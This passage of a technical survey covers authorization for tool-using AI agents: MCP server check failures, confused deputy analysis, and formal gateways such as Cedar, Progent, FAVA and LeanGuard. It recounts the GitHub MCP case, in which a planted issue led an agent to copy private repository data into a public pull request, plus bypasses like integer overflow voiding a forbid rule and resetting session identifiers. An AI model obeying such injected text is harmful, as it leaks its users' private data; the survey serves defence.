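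The analyser MCPAuthChecker first finds where a server's code starts handling an incoming tool call. This is difficult because MCP has no standard entry point, so the analyser has to recognise seven ways of registering a tool. It then follows the code from each entry point to sensitive operations, such as running a command or writing a file, and looks for an authorization check along the way. If it finds a check whose effect on different callers is unclear, it runs the server and makes a test call.

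Huang and colleagues classed 2,846 of 6,137 public servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. They found three patterns, and some servers had more than one:

| Pattern | Servers |
|---|---|
| No authorization check | 1,279 |
| One check, with the result stored and reused | 242 |
| Checks at run time that rely on shared state or are incomplete | 1,639 |

The detailed results list only 2,554 secure servers, which leaves 737 without a verdict. Of the servers that received a verdict, 52.7% were insecure. Popular servers did no better, as only 23 of the 66 with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were secure.

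These figures count missing or weak checks, but an attacker would still have to reach the server to exploit them. Many MCP servers run as local processes that only one client can call, so they may not need to identify their callers. Huang and colleagues made their test calls through a proxy that treats local and networked servers alike. The analyser also missed 8% to 10% of the authorization it should have detected, which could make some secure servers look insecure. Still, eight of the 87 popular MCP projects in a separate review had authentication faults that could let an attacker run commands on the server's machine.

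The remedy is to tie each authorization to the caller who obtained it. Huang and colleagues propose a separate session for each connection. However, the server in their sample code compares a stored client name with one the caller supplies, and a dishonest caller could give the right name. The current Model Context Protocol guidance is stricter. The protocol no longer has sessions, so a server that uses authorization must verify every request. Any data it keeps between requests should be stored under a user ID taken from the verified token.

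### Injected text that uses the user's authority

An attack can succeed even when every component identifies its caller correctly. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a user whose agent connects to GitHub with the user's authority, which covers one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can open an issue, such as a bug report, in the public repository. The researchers planted an issue containing instructions for the agent and then, acting as the user, asked the agent to look at the repository's open issues.

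The agent, running on Claude 4 Opus, followed the planted instructions. It read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change that anyone could see. These details included the name of a private project and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop, the application used, asks the user to approve each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow".

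The researchers demonstrated this attack on their own repositories, though Shen and colleagues list what appears to be the same case as an attack by outsiders. Either way, the tools were genuine and the agent's access was valid, so GitHub could not have solved the problem by fixing a bug in its server. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison attributes the danger to the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out.

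The case fits Gallo's definition if the issue counts as a request and its author as the requester. The author could not read the private repositories, but the agent could, and the issue caused it to do so. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats prompt injection as a form of confused deputy in which untrusted content exploits a user's authority.

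### Searching for a deputy gap

The first two conditions of the definition concern only permissions, so a solver can check them. Suppose the company starts filing invoices by region and lets its sales staff put questions to the invoice agent. Marta, a clerk in the northern office, may read only that region's invoices. The agent may read them all:

```
agent  =  a = "read" ∧ r begins with "finance/invoices/"
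marta  =  a = "read" ∧ r begins with "finance/invoices/north/"

gap    =  agent ∧ ¬marta
```

The solver finds that `gap` is satisfiable and returns a request such as reading `finance/invoices/south/0077.pdf`. The agent is a confused deputy if Marta asks it to summarise that file and it complies.

The formulas leave out the principal because the check must set it to `invoice-agent` in one policy and to `marta` in the other, while using the same action and resource in both. Zelkova's ordinary comparison uses the same principal in both policies. Marta's policy allows nothing to `invoice-agent`, so that comparison would report every file the agent can read as a gap, including the northern invoices. Barnett and colleagues' analyser similarly changes the principal when it evaluates a bucket's policy once for a role and once for the role's account.

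If Marta may read invoices only from the office network, the owner has to decide whether that condition applies to the address of her computer or of the agent's cloud server. An analysis that uses the same address for both could miss a real gap or report one that doesn't exist.

If the solver proves that `gap` is unsatisfiable, the agent has no privilege that Marta lacks and so cannot be Marta's confused deputy. This conclusion depends on the formulas covering all relevant policies and any other roles the agent can use. The owner must repeat the check for everyone else who can instruct the agent.

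A satisfiable result does not prove that an attack is possible. The compiler needed a gap to write its statistics, and the attack worked because users could choose a file within that gap. For the invoice agent, the owner would next check whether Marta can choose which file the agent opens. Because the agent accepts questions in plain language, the safest assumption is that she can.

### Granting only the intersection

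The gap disappears if the agent, when working for Marta, may do only what both of them may do:

```
granted  =  agent ∧ marta
         =  a = "read" ∧ r begins with "finance/invoices/north/"
```

No request can satisfy `granted ∧ ¬marta`, because Marta's policy would have to both allow it and not allow it. This is true whatever the two policies contain, so the owner doesn't need to rerun the check when they change. The system must still use Marta's current policy and identify her as the person the agent is working for.

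*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies this rule to the whole chain of people and agents that an instruction has passed through. This can be very restrictive. If Marta and a colleague from the southern office instruct the agent together, and the colleague may read only southern invoices, the intersection is empty, so the agent cannot open any invoices for them, even though each could read some alone.

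The intersection can also block the agent's housekeeping. If Marta may not write to the agent's log, the strict intersection stops the agent from recording her question there. The log therefore needs a separate permission that depends only on the agent's role, much as Tymshare let its compiler choose which authority to use. Ordinary code should decide when to use that permission and which file to write, because injected text might lead a model to treat an attacker's request as housekeeping. Gallo acknowledges this weakness and leaves it to the system that enforces the rules.

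Some useful requests fall outside the intersection too. Marta might be entitled to know the company's total sales but not to read the southern invoices, which the agent must read to calculate the total. The owner could provide a tool that returns only the total and give Marta explicit permission to use it. Before switching to the intersection, the owner can find such cases by using a lower bound, with a solver searching for a request that Marta's work requires but the intersection denies.

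### Conditions on the source of a request

A policy can also include the requester as a fact about the context:

```
allow   invoice-agent   read   finance/invoices/north/*   if  requester = marta
allow   invoice-agent   read   finance/invoices/south/*   if  requester = omar
```

A solver can prove that, under these rules, no request with `requester = marta` reads a southern invoice. The message queue example used the same kind of condition to accept messages only from `mytopic`, and it showed that the condition must fail when the source is missing.

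The proof treats `requester` as an input from the request and cannot show that it is correct. If the model supplies the value as an argument to a tool call, a sentence in a PDF could cause the model to write `omar`. The value should therefore come from a token that a component outside the model has verified.

Other safeguards control whose text reaches the agent. GitHub (2025) added a lockdown mode to its MCP server. In this mode, an agent sees content from a public repository only if the content's author has permission to change the repository's code, so a stranger's planted issue would not reach it. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* called an early proposal for this filter "interesting but crude", because it would probably hide many useful contributions. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public could hardly work with it. The filter also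 does not help if a trusted contributor pastes in a malicious passage from elsewhere.

Lockdown mode later had a confused deputy flaw of its own. According to *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, a server that several users shared over the network could run everyone's lockdown checks with the first user's credentials. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026) rates the flaw medium severity and notes that it could cause wrong decisions about which content to trust. If the first user's token expired, the protection could fail completely. GitHub fixed the flaw in version 1.1.2.

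### When the user and the agent are both entitled

Comparing the agent's access with its user's does not reveal the GitHub attack. The agent has the user's own access, so it can do nothing that the user cannot. The solver therefore proves that there is no deputy gap, and limiting the agent to the intersection of the two sets of permissions changes nothing.

Suppose the user wants to publish a project description from a private repository and asks the agent to copy it into the public one. On another day, a stranger's issue asks for the same thing. The agent makes the same requests both times. For the first of them, the read, the facts are:

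| | The user asks | A stranger's issue asks |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | the user's account | the user's account |
| Action | read | read |
| Resource | the private repository | the private repository |
| Does the agent have permission? | yes | yes |
| Does the user have permission? | yes | yes |
| Correct decision | allow | deny |

A policy that depends only on the principal, action and resource must give the same answer whenever those three are the same, so it gets one of the two columns wrong. Adding the time or network address generally doesn't help, because the stranger's text can take effect while the user is working as usual.

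Gallo proves a general version of this, modeling each use of a privilege as a triple (*o*, *r*, *ℓ*), where *ℓ* is its *lineage*, the chain of events that caused it. A policy that ignores *ℓ* cannot distinguish two uses with the same *o* and *r*, so writing a more detailed policy over *o* and *r* alone cannot solve the problem.

In principle, the missing fact could become another condition, such as `instruction-author = user`, which a solver could analyse like any other, but its true value is hard to find. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) separates two things that a system would need to know: which text contained the instruction that the agent followed, and where that text came from. Software can record where each document came from. But it has to infer which text led to a tool call from the workings of a neural network, and the paper does not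 assume that anyone can do this perfectly.

A cautious system could instead treat everything the agent has read as a possible cause. Gallo (2026), in *Full Provenance on the COSS Causal Axis*, gives a rule for actions with several causes. Unless somebody has explicitly authorised an exception, the action may use only authority that every cause carries:

*C(e) ⊆ C(p₁) ∩ C(p₂) ∩ … ∩ C(pₙ)*

Here *e* is the action, *p₁* to *pₙ* are its immediate causes, and *C* is the authority each cause carries. In the GitHub case, the causes are the user's instruction and the stranger's issue. If the issue carries only its author's authority, the agent cannot read the private repositories after reading the issue. Gallo proves that this rules out confused deputies if the record of causes is complete and the system checks every protected action against it.

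The rule would stop the invoice agent from working. A supplier has no access to the company's file store, so once the agent has read one supplier's PDF, the intersection is empty and the agent cannot open the next invoice. The owner would have to authorise exceptions, such as letting the agent continue to read invoices but not contracts. Each exception restores some authority that injected text could use. A less drastic option is for the gateway to use the same information to check where data may flow as the agent works.

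Limiting the agent's access to what its current task needs also leaves less for injected text to exploit. In the demonstration, the user asked only about issues in one public repository. If the agent had been able to access only that repository, it could not have read the private ones, no matter who wrote the instruction. Invariant Labs recommends a similar rule that limits the agent to one repository per session.

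Some attacks, however, use only the permissions the task requires. The invoice agent has to read every supplier's invoices and write to every supplier, and those permissions also let it follow an instruction in a PDF to send one supplier a competitor's prices.

### The reply from capability security

In Hardy's compiler example, the user gave the compiler a file name, and the operating system separately decided whether the compiler could write to that file. Hardy proposed combining the name and the permission in a *capability*, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to write to `(SYSX)BILL` would have no capability for it to supply, so knowing the file's name would not help.

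Marta's application could send the invoice agent a question along with capabilities for the northern invoices. The agent would have no general permission to open files by name, so if a PDF mentioned `finance/contracts/bank-loan.pdf`, the agent could repeat the name but not open the file. The agent would not need to recognise the attack, and nobody would have to compare its policy with Marta's, because its authority would come from Marta.

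Capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk gave what they believe was the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. They showed in a small programming language that capabilities stop an attacker from explicitly handing the deputy a target that the attacker may not use. But if the deputy already holds a capability for that target, the attacker may still influence whether the deputy uses it or what the deputy writes with it. Rajani and colleagues also found restrictions under which capabilities would be sufficient, but these make the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

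A user who wants an agent to copy a project description from a private repository into a public one must give the agent capabilities for both. If the agent reads an issue planted by a stranger during that task, the stranger doesn't have to supply a capability, only persuade the agent to use the ones it already has. A language model is especially vulnerable to this because it chooses among its tools by reading text.

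Rajani and colleagues prove that a program can avoid confused deputy attacks with fewer restrictions if it tracks the *provenance* of its data, meaning which principals have influenced each value. Their most complete version also tracks influence on the program's choices, such as which branch it takes. *Type-Confusion Security* (2026) presents a type system that checks programs before they run and accepts only those free of confused deputy attacks.

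Both methods depend on tracing influence through a program's individual commands. A language model has no comparable commands, and any text it has read may affect its next tool call. Full provenance tracking would therefore mark everything the invoice agent does after opening a supplier's PDF, including legitimate work, as influenced by that supplier.

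## Checking each tool call against a formal policy

The invoice agent's cloud policy cannot stop it from emailing one supplier a competitor's prices, because the cloud provider evaluates each request without information about the task, the earlier calls or where the data came from. A check on the agent's tool calls before they become cloud requests can use some of this information.

### What a cloud request leaves out

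A cloud policy can leave important details unchecked even in a single call. For example, it controls whether the agent may start the `scan-to-text` function, but not which file name the agent may pass to it, so the agent could use the function to obtain payroll files. A policy on tool calls can restrict the file name because the call contains it.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should decide what an agent may do at each tool call, using two records. One shows who gave the agent its authority, and the other shows where the content behind the call came from. A cloud policy contains at most part of the first record.

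Developers already write rules that depend on earlier calls. In *FAVA*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files that programmers keep for coding agents in public GitHub projects. In 90% of the projects, these files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. More than 40% had nested conditions. These rules are only instructions to the model, so an agent can still break them.

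### A gateway between the agent and its tools

An agent acts on the world through its tools, so AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking each tool call at a gateway. The gateway sits outside the model and passes on only the calls the policy allows. Injected text can override an instruction in the prompt, and checks scattered through the code of many tools are hard to audit.

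AWS sells such a gateway as part of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. The policy feature came out of preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway leaves out any that the policy would always deny.

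A policy on tool calls can rely on facts that are not equally trustworthy. In one of AWS's examples, a shop's agent may give bulk discounts to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token, which the model cannot alter. The quantity comes from the model's tool call, so it may be a mistake or the result of a prompt injection. The gateway cannot verify the quantity, but it can refuse values outside the limits.

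The gateway must also meet Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement of complete mediation. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says that the service checks all agent traffic that passes through its gateways. But an agent with a shell and its own credential for the file store could bypass the gateway. The invoice agent's owner should therefore move the file store's credential from the agent to the gateway. The owner should also move the permission to start `scan-to-text`, or the agent could start the function directly with any file name.

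### Permit and forbid rules in Cedar

AgentCore's customers write their policies in Cedar, the language that Restricter works on. AWS designed Cedar so that solvers could analyze policies written in it. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) explains the language with an application for shared to-do lists. A *schema* declares the types of things in the application, such as users, teams and lists. It also defines each type's attributes, such as a list's owner, and which actions apply to which types. Things can belong to groups, so a rule about a team covers everyone in it.

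Each rule either permits or forbids requests. Its *scope* names the principal, action and resource, any of which may be left open, and an optional condition can narrow the rule further. Like cloud policies, Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does.

Before a policy takes effect, a validator can check it against the schema. It rejects misspelled attributes and comparisons between different types. If an attribute is optional, the rule must test whether it exists before using its value, so a Cedar author has to state what should happen when it is missing. In the cloud policy for the message queue, by contrast, a missing source made the condition true without anyone noticing.

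The validator cannot rule out every error. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores a rule whose evaluation ends in an error, which is risky for a forbid rule. Suppose a shop forbids a refund if 100 times the number of items exceeds 50,000. If the model supplies a large enough number, the multiplication overflows Cedar's 64-bit integers, and Cedar ignores the forbid rule. Any matching permit rule then allows the refund.

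### The invoice agent's rules

AgentCore generates the schema from the gateway's list of MCP tools. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool becomes an action, the gateway itself is the only type of resource, and a tool's arguments appear under `context.input`. In Cedar, the file name is therefore an argument, whereas in the cloud policy it was the resource. With AWS's long name for the gateway shortened, the owner's two rules could be:

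```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::IamEntity,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Files___read",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:…:gateway/finance"
) when {
  principal.id like "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/invoice-agent/*" &&
  context.input.path like "finance/invoices/*"
};

permit (
  principal is AgentCore::IamEntity,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Mail___send",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:…:gateway/finance"
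) when {
  principal.id like "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/invoice-agent/*" &&
  ["accounts@acme.example", "billing@birch.example"].contains(context.input.to)
} unless {
  context.input has cc
};
```

The first rule repeats the limit on the agent's cloud role. The second limits recipients, which the role's policy did not do. Without the second rule's last three lines, an injected instruction could make the agent address a message to Acme and copy a stranger using the optional `cc` field.

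The gateway checks the text of an argument, not how the tool will interpret it. If the file tool reads `..` as "the folder above", the name `finance/invoices/../payroll/march.csv` matches the pattern but opens a payroll file. The owner needs either a tool that rejects such names or a forbid rule for any path containing `..`.

### How Cedar's compiler compares policies

Cedar's *symbolic compiler* translates policies into formulas, which a solver compares in the same way as Zelkova's. But a Cedar decision depends on both the request and stored data, such as who owns a list or belongs to a team. The compiler therefore treats this data as unknown too. The formula represents it with unknown functions, such as one that gives each list's attributes and another that gives each user's teams. A proof then covers every possible set of owners and team members, so it still holds when they change.

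If the groups are left unknown, the solver might produce a counterexample in which team A belongs to team B and team B belongs to team A. Cedar does not allow such cycles, so the counterexample would be a false alarm. A constraint ruling out cycles among all possible teams could keep the solver running forever. Cutler and colleagues observe that a policy refers to only a few groups and members, so the compiler adds constraints only for those.

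Their translation is *decidable*, meaning a solver can always settle the question in principle. It is also *sound*, meaning a proved property holds, and *complete*, meaning every counterexample is real. In 2024 they had proved soundness and completeness only on paper. In *SymCert*, Torlak (2026) proves both properties for the full language, with proofs checked by Lean, a programming language that can also verify mathematics. The proofs cover five analyses, which check whether a policy allows everything, whether it denies everything, whether two policies are equivalent, whether they are disjoint, and whether one is contained in the other. Torlak describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete.

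An example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* shows how the comparison helps. A photo-sharing site lets people view their own photos and everyone's public images. A programmer splits this rule into two permit rules and a forbid rule for private photos. The tool reports that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive. The forbid rule overrides the owners' permit rule, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. Moving the exception into an `unless` clause on the second permit rule fixes this, and the tool proves the corrected version equivalent to the original.

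In Torlak's tests on eight example applications, the median query took less than 40 milliseconds to solve. The tool found redundant rules or unintended overlaps in three of the eight, even though Cedar's developers had published them as examples.

### Proof in advance and evaluation on one call

AgentCore uses Cedar both to analyse a policy before it takes effect and to decide individual calls:

| | Analysis in advance | Evaluation of one call |
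|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the policy stay within a limit for every possible call? | Does the policy allow this call? |
| Input | the policy, the schema and the limit | the policy and the call's actual values |
| Method | a solver searches for a violation | the gateway fills in the values and works out the result |
| Result | a proof or a counterexample | allow or deny |

Evaluating a call needs no solver, because every value in it is known. The gateway enforces the policy as written, including its mistakes. If the owner had forgotten the `cc` field, the gateway would allow messages that copy in strangers. Only a gateway can stop a message, but analysis would find this mistake if the owner compared the policy with a bound that excludes copies.

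When a customer attaches policies, AgentCore checks them for general faults. For example, it rejects a permit rule that requires a customer's tier to be both gold and platinum, since no request could satisfy it. It does not compare the policies with the owner's bounds, but the owner can do this with the open-source command-line tool that AWS released in 2025. The tool would also catch the refund rule that fails on large numbers, because the compiler's formulas represent evaluation errors.

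### Rules about earlier calls

Cedar evaluates only the current call. AgentCore now also accepts policies in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that adds conditions on what happened earlier in a session. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if another tool has approved, within the past hour, a sale of the same stock in the same quantity. Other conditions can count calls or keep a running total below a budget.

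The rules depend on the session identifier, which the calling software supplies. A new identifier starts an empty history, so a limit of five emails per session would not stop an agent that could begin a new session after every fifth email. Code outside the model should therefore choose the identifier. Each condition can cover at most the previous 24 hours. If a customer adds or changes such a rule, AWS ends the open sessions, because their recorded history no longer matches the policy.

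In an example from *Tether* (2026), the owner of a protected file, `data/servers.csv`, wants to prevent an agent from uploading it, but the agent might first copy the file under another name. The Cedar policy can only list the one report that the agent may upload. With separate tools for writing and copying files, a Dogwood policy can use the history to forbid the upload of any copy that the agent has not since rewritten. If the agent has a general shell instead, each event in the history is a line of commands, and the policy can only approximate the rule by matching text.

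Torlak's proofs cover Cedar, which has no conditions on history, so they do not extend to Dogwood's history conditions. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that Dogwood's public repository describes its interpreter as a reference that is not for production use.

### Permissions that change during a task

A fixed policy has to cover all of the agent's work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead narrows the policy to the current task and updates it as the agent learns more. Its policies allow or forbid calls based on the tool's name and arguments. A language model writes the first policy from the user's instruction and proposes changes after each result.

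In one example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the Slack account, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. One of the recent messages contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which might lead the model to propose a mail-sending tool as well.

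Progent does not rely on the model to recognise the attack. For each proposed policy *P′*, an SMT solver compares it with the current policy *P*:

```
search for a call that satisfies   P′ ∧ ¬P

none exists   →   the new policy only narrows: apply it
one exists    →   the new policy adds something: ask for approval
```

An update that adds any permission needs approval, even if it removes ten others. Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls can never grow without approval, a property they call *monotonic confinement*. Adding the Slack tools needs approval, limiting posts to one account does not, and adding the mail-sending tool needs approval again.

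On AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could plausibly read each of those. However, the protection depends on the approver's judgment. Progent can be set to approve every expansion automatically, in which case the theorem still holds but provides no protection.

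### Following data through a graph

Zhang and colleagues' system, FAVA, checks where information would flow if the next tool call went ahead. A language model first extracts facts, such as which files are sensitive, from the task and the record of earlier calls. Ordinary code then turns these facts into a graph whose nodes include files, tool calls and destinations, and whose arrows show how they depend on one another. The Z3 solver checks this graph before each call that would have an effect.

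The formula has two kinds of true-or-false variable:

- *H[v, ℓ]* means that node *v* carries label *ℓ*, such as "secret".
- *A[v, c]* means that node *v* receives capability *c*, such as sending data over the network.

A node carries a label if the evidence or policy assigns the label to it, or if an earlier node with an arrow to it carries the label. A trusted tool can remove a label, for example by blacking out account numbers. A summary by a language model does not count. The policy then rules out certain combinations:

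*¬(H[v, secret] ∧ A[v, net:send])*

Suppose an injected instruction makes the invoice agent read the bank loan and attach it to an email:

```
bank-loan.pdf  →  read file  →  write reply  →  send mail
   secret          secret         secret         secret + net:send
```

The label passes along the arrows to the last node, which needs permission to send. The policy forbids that combination, so the constraints contradict each other and FAVA blocks the call. A second run of the solver finds the path that caused the violation. The same formula can express rules about order, such as permitting a code commit only if an earlier node records that the tests passed.

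FAVA uses a solver, but its check is closer to evaluation than to analysis in advance. It covers one finite graph at one moment and proves nothing about calls the agent has yet to make. An ordinary graph search would probably find the same forbidden paths. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy on one test set fell from 90.8% to 25.8% when they replaced the solver with a rule that checks only single nodes. This result shows that following the graph's arrows matters, but it doesn't show that doing so requires a solver.

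FAVA made the correct decision in 90.5% of 801 cases. The figure hides a large difference between harmful and harmless cases:

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, recorded runs | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |

In the first two sets, FAVA allowed only 3 of 72 harmless tasks. A gateway that blocked everything would have scored 92.6% on OctoBench, better than FAVA's 90.8%, and 84.4% on OpenAgentSafety, the same as FAVA. The perfect results on the recorded runs are weak evidence, because the benchmark supplied the evidence about each violation and FAVA attached it to the right nodes.

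Many of the false blocks came from facts extracted by the language model. In one case, an agent had to format an apology that quoted the original offensive remark, and FAVA treated the quotation as new abuse. FAVA also blocks a call when the solver finds no violation but the extracted description remains sensitive or ambiguous. The solver took a median of less than a millisecond, but none of the graphs in this test had more than ten nodes. Preparing the first graph took 18.9 seconds on average.

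### Proved rules about order

LeanGuard leaves language models out of the decision on each call. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write policies as Lean programs, with help from a model whose drafts people review and correct. Once finished, a policy stays fixed. Its rules can refer to the history of calls with three operators:

- *PREVIOUS* requires that something held at the last relevant event.
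- *ONCE* requires that it held at some earlier event.
- *SINCE* requires that it has held continuously since a certain event.

Each operator can have a time limit and can apply to one conversation, person or resource. A rule can thus require that the agent has looked up this particular order, whatever else it did in between. For the invoice agent, rules covering one conversation might be:

```
permit    send mail to supplier s
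require   ONCE (read an invoice from s)
require   not ONCE (read an invoice from any other supplier)
```

These rules would stop the email with a competitor's prices, which no policy on single calls could reliably do. The owner would have to start a new conversation for each supplier and make sure the agent carried no notes from one to the next. The agent also couldn't compare two suppliers' prices and then write to either of them in the same conversation.

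The gateway lets a call through under these conditions:

```
allow  ⇔  at least one permit holds  ∧  every applicable requirement holds
          ∧  no forbid holds  ∧  no rule fails with an error
```

The last condition differs from how Cedar handles errors. If a forbid rule overflows or lacks a fact it needs, LeanGuard blocks the call, whereas Cedar ignores the rule.

Sankar and colleagues use an existing Lean library for temporal logic to define what these rules mean, separately from the program that evaluates them. They then prove that the definition and the program agree for every policy and every history. This theorem, *admission soundness*, guarantees that any call LeanGuard allows satisfies the policy under that definition. Lean checks the proof when the policy is built, so LeanGuard only has to evaluate the policy for each call.

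Facts about the outside world come from trusted software. In one test case, a message returned by a shop's tool contains an instruction to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card and a false note that the customer has agreed. LeanGuard ignores the note because text in a tool's output does not count as evidence. It denies the call, and the agent has to ask the customer. The customer's confirmation then applies only to that exact exchange, and only once.

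### What blocking costs

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. One benchmark, DTap, includes *direct* attacks, in which the harmful instruction is in the user's message, and *indirect* attacks, in which it is in data the agent reads. In this test, the policy let agents read customers' records and public data but did not let them change anything.

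| DTap domains | Harmless tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% |
| All except medical | 60.2% → 24.3% | 59.9% → 2.5% |
| Telecom only | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |

Indirect attacks fell from 22.3% to 3.8% across the seven domains. These rates exclude episodes that ended without a verdict, and there were more of those with LeanGuard than without it.

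The drop in useful work came mainly from what the policy prohibited. Agents failed 1,918 harmless cases with LeanGuard that they had solved without it. In half of them, the policy blocked the registration of a medical patient, so everything that depended on the patient failed too. Most of the others needed a change such as a booking, a trade or an email. With LeanGuard, agents completed no harmless tasks in travel, finance or law. Telecom tasks rarely require changes, and there LeanGuard stopped nearly all direct attacks with no measurable loss of useful work.

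A second benchmark, τ²-bench, gives a better idea of how much LeanGuard lowers task success when a policy fits the job. Agents handle customer service for shops, airlines and telephone companies under written business rules, and Sankar and colleagues translated the rules about tool calls into Lean. LeanGuard reduced the number of forbidden calls that agents carried out and that changed something from at least 33 to zero, as the theorem guarantees. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when a denied agent learned only that its call had not run. It fell to 70.9% when the agent also received the broken rule and a hint, though this smaller drop could be due to chance. The drop was concentrated in the shop tasks, where success fell from 73.9% to 66.0% even with the hints.

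The same tests help explain why rules on tool names and arguments are not enough. At least one completed call broke LeanGuard's rules in 2.6% of episodes with Progent and 2.0% without any guard, a difference that was not significant. Most violations involved the order of calls or the current state of an account, such as changing a telephone line before identifying the customer. The comparison favours LeanGuard because its own rules define a violation, but it shows a kind of error that Progent's rules cannot describe.

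Soundness does not limit over-blocking, because a gateway that denies every call is still sound. The invoice agent's owner can already check for over-blocking with the lower bound, since a solver can prove that a Cedar policy permits every call in it. LeanGuard's rules can contain arbitrary Lean code, so an automatic proof may not be possible, but its users could test the policy on the calls that ordinary tasks need before deploying it. Even a few such tests would have shown that nobody could register a patient. FAVA's false blocks are harder to predict, because they depend on what a language model extracts from each task.

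### What each proof trusts

Each guarantee rests on different assumptions:

| System | What the proof establishes | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's analysis | the property holds for every request that fits the schema | the SMT solver, and the match between the proved code and the code in use |
| Progent | permissions never grow without approval | the first policy, the solver and the approver |
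| FAVA | an allowed call creates no forbidden flow in the graph | every label and arrow in the graph, and the tools trusted to remove labels |
| LeanGuard | every allowed call satisfies the written rules | the rules themselves, and the software that reports account data and confirmations |

AWS narrows one of these gaps by testing. Its analysis service runs a Rust version of the compiler, and every day AWS compares that version with the proved one on random inputs. Earlier tests of this kind found nearly two dozen bugs in Cedar's main engine, according to Cutler and colleagues.

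LeanGuard's confirmations are a weaker point. In the customer-service tests, a language model stood in for the trusted confirmation screen and sometimes recorded a confirmation incorrectly. Because the evidence LeanGuard received still satisfied the rule, it allowed the call and the theorem held.

All four systems depend on complete mediation, and none controls what an agent tells its user. On DTap, 289 attacks succeeded against LeanGuard, even though it allowed no call that changed anything in any of them and no call at all in 158. The harm came from what the agent said in its reply, such as a wrong bill amount or a false diagnosis. Similarly, a line hidden in a supplier's PDF could lead the invoice agent to report that an inflated invoice is correct, and the owner might then pay it.

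## Turning written instructions into verified policies

LeanGuard's theorem guarantees that every call it allows satisfies the written rules, but not that the rules match what the agent's owner wanted. *Intent Formalization* (2026) makes the same distinction between a specification, which describes what software should do, and verification, which checks that the software does it. Owners usually state their wishes in ordinary English, which somebody has to translate into a policy. Language models can now draft the translation, and a solver can check the draft, but only against limits that somebody has also written in a formal language.

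### Valid, within bounds and as intended

A drafted policy can be right in three senses:

- It is *valid* if it parses and uses only the names that the schema declares.
- It is *within its bounds* if it allows everything in the lower bound and nothing outside the upper bound.
- It is *as intended* if it allows exactly the requests that its owner wants to allow.

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give an example of a policy that is valid but breaks its bounds. A company's finance managers may issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have approval, unless the request comes from the company's network. In simplified notation, a natural first draft is:

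```
permit   finance manager   issue payment   if  business hours ∧ invoice approved
permit   finance manager   issue payment   if  company network
```

The draft lets a manager on the company's network issue a payment at midnight. If the upper bound rules out payments outside business hours, a solver finds this mistake and returns such a payment as a counterexample.

A policy can also meet its bounds and still be wrong. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, imagine a musician who shares an album through a web app under the rule "Band members may download any track." A model could translate this into either of two Cedar conditions:

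```
principal.role == "band member"
resource.album.band.members.contains(principal)
```

The condition on `role` allows members of any band, while the longer condition allows only members of the band that made the album. If the model uses `role` in the policy and in both bounds, the solver proves that the policy meets its bounds, even though members of other bands can download the album. Further solving would not reveal the mistake, because the formulas don't include which band a person belongs to.

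### How AutoCedar builds its bounds

Vatsa and colleagues built AutoCedar to settle such questions before anyone writes the policy. It starts from a document of access rules and breaks the work into small statements. A reviewer, either a person or a language model, approves or rejects each one. In the album example, the document also lets the producer download tracks, bars everyone from downloading embargoed tracks, and denies every request it does not describe.

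A model first proposes the schema. This is where the reviewer has to notice that a bare `role` cannot tell one band from another.

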